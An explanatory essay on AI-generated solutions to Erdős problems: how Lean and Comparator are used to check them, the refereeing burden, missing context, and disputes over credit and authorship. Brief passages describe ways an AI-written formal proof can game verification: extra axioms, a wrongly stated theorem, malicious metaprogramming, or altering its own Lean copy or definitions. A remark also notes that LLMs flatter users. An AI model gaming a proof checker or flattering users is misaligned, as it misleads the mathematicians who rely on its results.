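After several months of such claims, the Erdős problems community put a guidance page on its wiki for people who think an AI tool has solved an open Erdős problem. On 12 February 2026, Tao recommended the page to a wider audience. The organisers of First Proof were about to publish their solutions, and he expected many claimed proofs, "both trustworthy and dubious". He said much of the page's advice on increasing confidence in an AI proof also applied outside the Erdős problems.

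Most of Tao's post is about Lean. He wrote that Lean, used correctly, can provide extremely high confidence that a proof establishes the desired claim. But if an AI wrote the Lean proof without expert supervision, the resulting certificate may be "unsatisfactory or even worthless". He named the two gaps described above, extra axioms and a subtly wrong statement, and said that the second is a particular risk when AI has also written the statement. He also warned about malicious metaprogramming, which is code that can interfere with Lean while it processes a proof. He linked to the Lean manual and a Lean community page called "Did you prove it?" for precautions.

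In December 2025, Rute complained that there was no clear guidance on using Lean to verify an important theorem. He didn't know that the community page already existed. Elliot Glazer thought the page would still leave many referees confused, and suspected that the best available advice was to "consult a Lean expert". He wanted a website where anyone could paste in a claimed proof and see what was wrong with it.

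Buzzard doubted that guidance would reach the people who most needed it. Cranks weren't going to read anything, he wrote, and were "just going to believe the LLM", which had learned to flatter its users. Better guidance can help someone like Price, who knew that he couldn't judge his own results and looked for people who could, but it does little for someone already convinced that their results are correct.

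### The cost of checking

By August 2026, Bloom was seeing more and more AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages. He told Quanta Magazine that a model finds the proof, checks it and writes it up, and that no human has read the result or is going to. Such a paper can take very little effort to produce, while a specialist might need days to find the first serious mistake.

Some of the papers may be right, so ignoring them isn't a good solution either. Litt had the same difficulty with First Proof in February. He told Scientific American that most of the proofs he had glanced at were bogus, though a few might be correct, and that the models were producing "a huge amount of garbage". Nature reports that referees were already overloaded with papers written by people.

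In spring 2026, Tao described mathematics as moving from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance". He divided the work on a problem into generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it, and argued that the three were starting to move at very different speeds. He cited the growing queue of claimed solutions on the AI contributions wiki as one example.

The preprint site arXiv tried to place more responsibility on authors. Its representative Thomas Dietterich clarified that authors are responsible for everything in their papers, including AI-generated errors and incorrect references, according to The Aperiodical. This gives authors a reason to check their work, but those who can't understand their own proofs still need someone else to read them.

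Formal proof could reduce the burden far more. If a 150-page argument comes with a complete Lean proof, a computer can verify every step. A person still has to read the statement and any unusual definitions in it, which might take up half a page. The author, or the author's software, does the extra work of writing the Lean version.

That extra work can be enormous. OpenAI's prose proof for the unit distance problem was 18 pages long, but Epoch AI reports that a Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. It was so long mainly because the prose proof cited a deep theorem that wasn't yet in Lean's standard library, so the formal version had to include a proof of it from first principles.

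Few people could have formalized such a proof by hand. On 26 June, five weeks after OpenAI announced its counterexample, Alexeev announced that he had guided ChatGPT to a complete formalization. He was working at OpenAI by then and had used its new model Sol.

Checking tools also came into wider use during the year. In December 2025, Rute thought Comparator was at best in beta and didn't know whether anyone used it. By September 2026, Adamczewski and Bloom accepted a solution in their test only if it passed Comparator. Their setup kept the checker separate from the model's working environment, so a model couldn't pass by altering its own copy of Lean or Mathlib. It also rejected any submission that changed a definition used in the statement, which would be a less obvious way to replace the problem with an easier one.

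These changes help most with checking that a proof is valid. A person still has to judge whether the statement is the intended one, and Jiang and colleagues stress that a checked proof doesn't by itself show that a result is new. Lean may also do little to help people understand a proof. According to Physics World, the mathematician David Bessis argues that people can't always follow a proof that Lean can verify, so mathematicians may lose some of the insight they normally get from a new proof. Bloom's efforts to make sense of Astra's verified proofs support his argument.

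## Who wrote the results up, and who got the credit?

The accepted proof of Problem 728 was a file of Lean code, which few mathematicians would want to read. The proof was almost certainly correct, but nobody could easily tell from the code how complex or original the argument was. Sothanaphan used ChatGPT to turn the code into a paper and published links to the conversations, so we know more about how this paper was written than we do for most others.

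### How ChatGPT drafted the paper on Problem 728

Sothanaphan improved the presentation over many drafts and added the related literature. He writes that ChatGPT "penned" a large fraction of the words. But he rewrote significant parts himself, so none of the drafts in the shared conversation is the final paper.

He also checked everything by hand, to roughly the standard he would want before sending his own work to a journal. This was necessary because Lean had verified the code but not the prose. To help readers compare the prose with the code, the paper includes a table that matches each lemma with the part of the Lean file that proves it. The paper includes one lemma only because the Lean file uses it.

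Sothanaphan had finished a version of the paper before Pomerance wrote his note, and by 27 January had expanded the paper to cover the note and the two related problems.

Tao wrote that this new ability to write and rewrite an exposition quickly interested him more than the solution. A readable paper normally takes so long to write that its authors rarely rework the whole thing. If a referee objects to a lemma, the authors usually change only that lemma, because a bigger revision takes more work and might introduce new errors. With AI, someone who didn't find the proof can produce a version for a particular audience, and a proof assistant such as Lean can help catch mistakes.

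Tao imagined one official paper, written to the highest standard, alongside many looser AI-generated versions. He preferred that people write the essential parts of the official paper, though he could see a case for leaving routine proofs to AI and Lean.

The write-up of Problem 1196 went less well. GPT-5.4 Pro produced its own paper in about half an hour, and Lichtman thought the output was poor. In the comments on Bloom's entry for the problem, Tao suggested that models had become rather good at explaining a story people had already worked out, but still weak at constructing a new one. He also noticed that AI proofs tend to dwell on routine steps without stressing the most original ones. His first point may explain why the write-up of 728 went better. The proof of 728 resembled Pomerance's earlier work, so much of the explanation already existed, whereas the proof of 1196 took an approach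 that specialists had missed.

An AI summary of a good paper can still be wrong. After the eight-author paper on Problem 1196 was posted, a reader had ChatGPT draw a poster about the result. Another reader listed four major errors in the poster, including a mistake about the random chain at the centre of the proof, and credited GPT-5.5 Thinking with helping to find them.

### Proofs without context

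The AI contributions wiki warns that an AI proof may lack the context a human author would normally supply. Someone who has spent months on a problem can usually explain where the idea came from, which other approaches failed and what else the method might prove. Tao has compared solving a problem with AI to taking a helicopter to a place instead of hiking there, since you arrive but miss the journey.

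The unit distance proof has a small example of this. OpenAI's model used an infinite tower of larger and larger number systems, in which each step multiplies the "degree" (a measure of size) by 3. Alon, Bloom and colleagues write in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that steps that multiply it by 2 are slightly simpler to work with, and that the reason for the model's choice is unclear. They could have asked a human author, but here their only clue was a line in the model's reasoning about "nuisances" that might disappear with 3.

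A commenter on Problem 1196 asked GPT-5.4 Pro, in the same chat that had produced the proof, to audit how it had found the argument. Tao found the answer somewhat helpful but inconclusive about the most important steps. According to an AI-written summary of the audit, the successful approach had survived because its defects were "more repairable" than those of the others. This could be right, but a model can also generate a plausible explanation afterwards.

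Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, argues in a guest post on Tao's blog that academic mathematics is about understanding, not just answers, and that an impenetrable solution is "barely progress at all". His title, *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), uses a programmer's term for the work that quick, messy code leaves for later.

He sees a list of open problems as an invitation to other mathematicians. Those who accept it benefit from the community's guidance, and in return they try to help others understand their solution and pose new problems when they can. For example, Maryna Viazovska solved a problem that Cohn had worked on for years. He would have liked to solve it himself, but her solution opened up many lines of work he could contribute to.

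He thinks AI models are much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions. They often produce what he calls "math slop", which may be correct and contain new ideas but is cryptic, poorly motivated and full of unnecessary calculations. He concedes that human work often goes through a similar stage, but says people try hard not to leave it like that.

Cohn's example of a proof that others can't absorb is by a person, Shinichi Mochizuki. He has claimed a proof of the abc conjecture, a famous statement about sums of whole numbers, but most mathematicians haven't been able to understand it fully. Even if the proof is valid, as Cohn assumes for the sake of argument, its influence has been limited. People can therefore write unintelligible proofs too, but AI makes the problem more common because it can produce difficult proofs so easily.

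### Adding the context afterwards

People can add the missing explanation later. Van Doorn does this when he simplifies and generalises a model's ideas, and Alon and colleagues did it for the unit distance problem.

The model's original argument needed many primes to behave in a special way at every level of its tower of number systems. After reading it, Will Sawin realised that one prime was enough. Alon and colleagues used his idea to write a simpler proof, and describe the model's version as "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect. They also explain that the model's new step was to let the number systems grow without limit, whereas Erdős's square grids can be described using a single number system. Other mathematicians had already used such towers to construct codes and sphere packings.

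The simple proof gives a much weaker bound than the best one. It gives at least n^(1+δ) unit distances, where δ is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. With δ that small, n must have about 5 × 10³⁶ digits before the bound exceeds the roughly 2n unit distances of an ordinary square grid. OpenAI (2026) reported that a separate refinement by Sawin increases δ to 0.014, for which about 22 digits are enough. The model's original proof gave no explicit value for δ. People had therefore improved the proof in two separate ways, by making it easier to read and by strengthening its bound.

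Models can also help recover context. Tao had Gemini compare the reruns of Problem 1196 with earlier work on the prime factors of random numbers. He then described a random process that links the AI proofs to that work, and used it to sketch weak forms of several classical theorems. The Decoder reported that when the first proof appeared, Tao had said the connection could be a meaningful contribution "well beyond" the Erdős problem itself. Much of this wider value came from the analysis in the following weeks.

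These results were unusually interesting, though, and leading experts were willing to spend time on them. Nine well-known mathematicians can't write a companion paper for every proof in a release of several hundred. Mathematicians also get less credit, as Cohn points out, for following up on or polishing a discovery, even when they understand it better than the person who made it. He expects this to change, perhaps quickly.

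### The names attached to six solutions

Credit for a mathematical result can appear in several places. Bloom's site usually has a sentence about who solved the problem, a paper has authors and acknowledgements, and a company may publish its own announcement. *Mathematicians confirm that GPT-5.2 Pro solves Erdös problem* (Hüseynzadə, 2026) gives the site's wording for Problem 281 as "Provided by Somani using ChatGPT", but this is second-hand and may not be exact.

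| Problem | Credit on the site, the wiki or in an announcement | Author of the paper or proof | Credit to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 728 | Tao: AI solved it "more or less autonomously" | Sothanaphan | The abstract names GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, "operated by Kevin Barreto" |
| 281 | Site, according to Hüseynzadə: Somani, using ChatGPT; wiki: an AI proof with comparable earlier literature | Somani shared the proof | GPT-5.2 Pro wrote it |
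| 848 | Comment thread: earlier steps by van Doorn, Cambie and Weisenberg | Sawhney and Sellke, in a collection of GPT-5 experiments | They credit GPT-5 with a key step |
| 1051 | Google DeepMind's study: Aletheia | The study's 24 authors; Barreto, Kang and colleagues for the generalisation | Aletheia for the first proof; Aletheia and Gemini Deep Think for part of the generalisation |
| 1196 | Site: "GPT-5.4 Pro (prompted by Price)", with additional thanks to Price | Eight people, including Price, Barreto, Lichtman and Tao | The abstract says the model's output suggested the method |
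| 90 (unit distance) | OpenAI: an internal model | "OpenAI" for the original; nine mathematicians for the companion paper | Alon and colleagues: the result is "due to an internal model at OpenAI" |

None of these papers lists a model as an author. The models appear instead in abstracts, explanatory notes and announcements, often with more credit for the central idea than any human author.

Price's credit varies the most. Bloom's site credits him with prompting the model for Problem 1196, while the paper by Alexeev and colleagues lists him as an author alongside Tao and Lichtman. The names on that paper are in alphabetical order, as is usual in mathematics, so the order doesn't show who did what. Sothanaphan's paper on Problem 728 doesn't name Price, though he and Barreto had obtained the first proof together. Sothanaphan thanks three people only by username, so Price could be one of them.

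Journalists tended to credit the person before the AI. Scientific American's headline credited "an amateur" with solving the problem "by asking AI". heise online's *Creative solution* began by saying that Price had solved it with a single prompt.

Bloom's site doesn't word its credits consistently either. Another entry from the same spring credits a solution to "Chojecki and GPT-5.4 Pro", which makes the person and the model sound like partners. Chojecki may have contributed more mathematics than Price did, but a reader can't tell from the credit line.

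Listing "OpenAI" as an author doesn't show which people were involved. Alon and colleagues explain in a footnote that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then refined the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The company's announcement doesn't name those people. Scientific American reported that the outside experts had seen only an edited version of the model's output, so they couldn't judge how much the editing had changed. The nine mathematicians wrote their remarks without the company's direct involvement.

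The names on a paper can also give people too much credit, as van Doorn admits of many of his own recent papers.

### Two company claims

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had found the ten solutions during Sawhney and Sellke's literature search, but they were already published, so the problems were not previously unsolved.

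Bloom replied on 17 October that Weil's claim was "a dramatic misrepresentation". He wrote that GPT-5 had found references he personally hadn't known about. Weil later deleted his post. The claim took credit away from the mathematicians who had solved the problems, in some cases decades earlier. It also drew attention away from the useful result, which was that a model had found papers people had missed.

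Sawhney and Sellke described the finds correctly in their paper the following month, so the error was only in the company's publicity.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, credited GPT-5.2 Pro in a post about the Erdős problems in January 2026. This claim was more defensible, since the model had produced new arguments that month. But for Problem 728, naming only the model leaves out Aristotle, which belongs to a different company. Sothanaphan treats the two together as the system that solved the problem. For Problem 281, naming only the model leaves out the mathematicians whose theorems already gave the result.

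Both posts were too short to list the contributors. But an executive has a commercial reason to credit only the company's product, so readers should treat such a credit as advertising until they have seen the details.

### Who deserves the credit?

The person who typed the prompt has a reasonable claim to credit, since nobody else had obtained the proof. But Price's prompt for Problem 1196 contained no mathematical idea, and the same model usually produced a claimed proof when others reran the prompt. It seems fair to credit him with finding the solution but not with devising it. Sawhney's prompt for Problem 848, by contrast, suggested a strategy based on Cambie's comment, so "prompted by" can describe anything from pasting in a question to doing part of the mathematics.

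People who check a proof turn a claim into something others can use. Without KoishiChan's literature search, the proof of Problem 281 might still be mistaken for the first solution. However, mathematicians have never made referees co-authors, and if everyone who confirms a proof becomes an author, the author list no longer shows who had the ideas. Leaving checkers off the list made more sense when finding proofs was the hard part. If models can produce more proofs than people can read, careful checking deserves more than a line of thanks, though it still isn't the same contribution as discovery.

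The model often supplied the central idea, so leaving it out would give a false account of what happened. But listing it as an author is a problem, because an author has to answer for mistakes and a model can't. It also can't reliably explain its choices later, as the audit of Problem 1196 showed. Bloom's wording for 1196 avoids this problem by crediting the model with the solution without making it responsible for a paper.

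The company has a claim to credit because it built the model and paid for the computing. For the unit distance problem, OpenAI also ran the search and arranged the checking. But it stressed that the model was general-purpose, not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem, so building it contributed only very indirectly to this proof. A company's claim is weaker still when a customer chose the question and put it to a public model. Few people would list the maker of a computer algebra program as an author, though no such program had produced an idea like the one in this proof.

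Earlier mathematicians may have the strongest claim to credit, since the models learned from their work. Alon and colleagues write that the unit distance proof relies crucially on ideas that "may, at least in retrospect", belong to several earlier groups of researchers. They hedge because outsiders can't tell whether the model took an idea from a particular paper. The same uncertainty applies to Pomerance's article and Problem 728. But mathematicians already cite whoever had an idea first, whether or not the later author had read the earlier work, and they can do the same for proofs by models.

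A short statement of who did what would settle more questions about credit than any choice of whose names to list. Sothanaphan's acknowledgements come close to this, because they describe what Barreto, Alexeev, KoishiChan and Tao each did. Such a statement relies on people reporting their own part honestly, but it gives readers a shared account of what happened, even if they disagree about the credit.

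The question of who should get credit also came up with much bigger results later in 2026. People generally describe the Navier–Stokes solution as OpenAI's, while one news page credits the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis to both Levent Alpöge and Claude.

### The rules on authorship

The preprint site arXiv announced its policy on generative AI in January 2023. Authors should report significant use of AI tools, following the standards of their subject, but may not list a tool as an author. Everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, however they were produced. The site's more recent clarification about AI-generated errors and false references applies the same principle.

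Many journals follow similar rules. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises publishers, said in 2023 that an AI tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. It asks authors who use AI tools to disclose how they used them.

These rules don't clearly cover "OpenAI" as an author. A company isn't an AI tool, and it can correct or withdraw a paper. But a reader with a question about the proof doesn't know whom to ask. OpenAI distributed the proof through its own announcement, so it didn't need a journal to accept a company as an author.

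The rule about responsibility is also awkward for someone like Price, who can't check the mathematics in a paper he signed. Other collaborations have a milder version of this problem, because specialists in different fields often rely on one another. Price's co-authors on the 1196 paper could check what he couldn't, but if he had published the model's output alone, no listed author could have checked it.

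Guidance for students is stricter about understanding. Etingof (2026), a guide for beginning researchers by the MIT mathematician Pavel Etingof, advises them to keep up with the mathematics in anything they discuss with AI and to check any AI output they use in a paper. MIT's *AI use*, a page for student researchers, asks them to acknowledge AI if it played a significant role beyond routine searching or proofreading. Students still get credit for the project but are fully responsible for its correctness. One of the page's tests is whether a student would be comfortable defending the work to a mentor.

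The Erdős community's written advice, which Tao recommended in February 2026, covers how to make sure a proof is correct, but not who should sign it. Bloom's site handles credit separately for each problem. Users are asked to cite Erdős's original papers when they refer to a problem, and the recommended citation for a page names only Bloom. Anyone crediting the solution to Problem 1196 therefore needs to cite the later paper or name the model and Price separately.

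A paper can follow all the usual disclosure rules and still leave the division of labour unclear. *Monotonicity of Erdős sums*, a November 2026 paper on a topic close to Problem 1196, has one human author. In a statement at the end, the author reports using Claude Opus 5 to develop and check the proofs, write and run code, search the literature, and draft and edit the text. The author also reports then reviewing and editing the content, and takes full responsibility for it. The statement is frank about the tools, but readers can't tell from it whether the main idea came from the author or from Claude.
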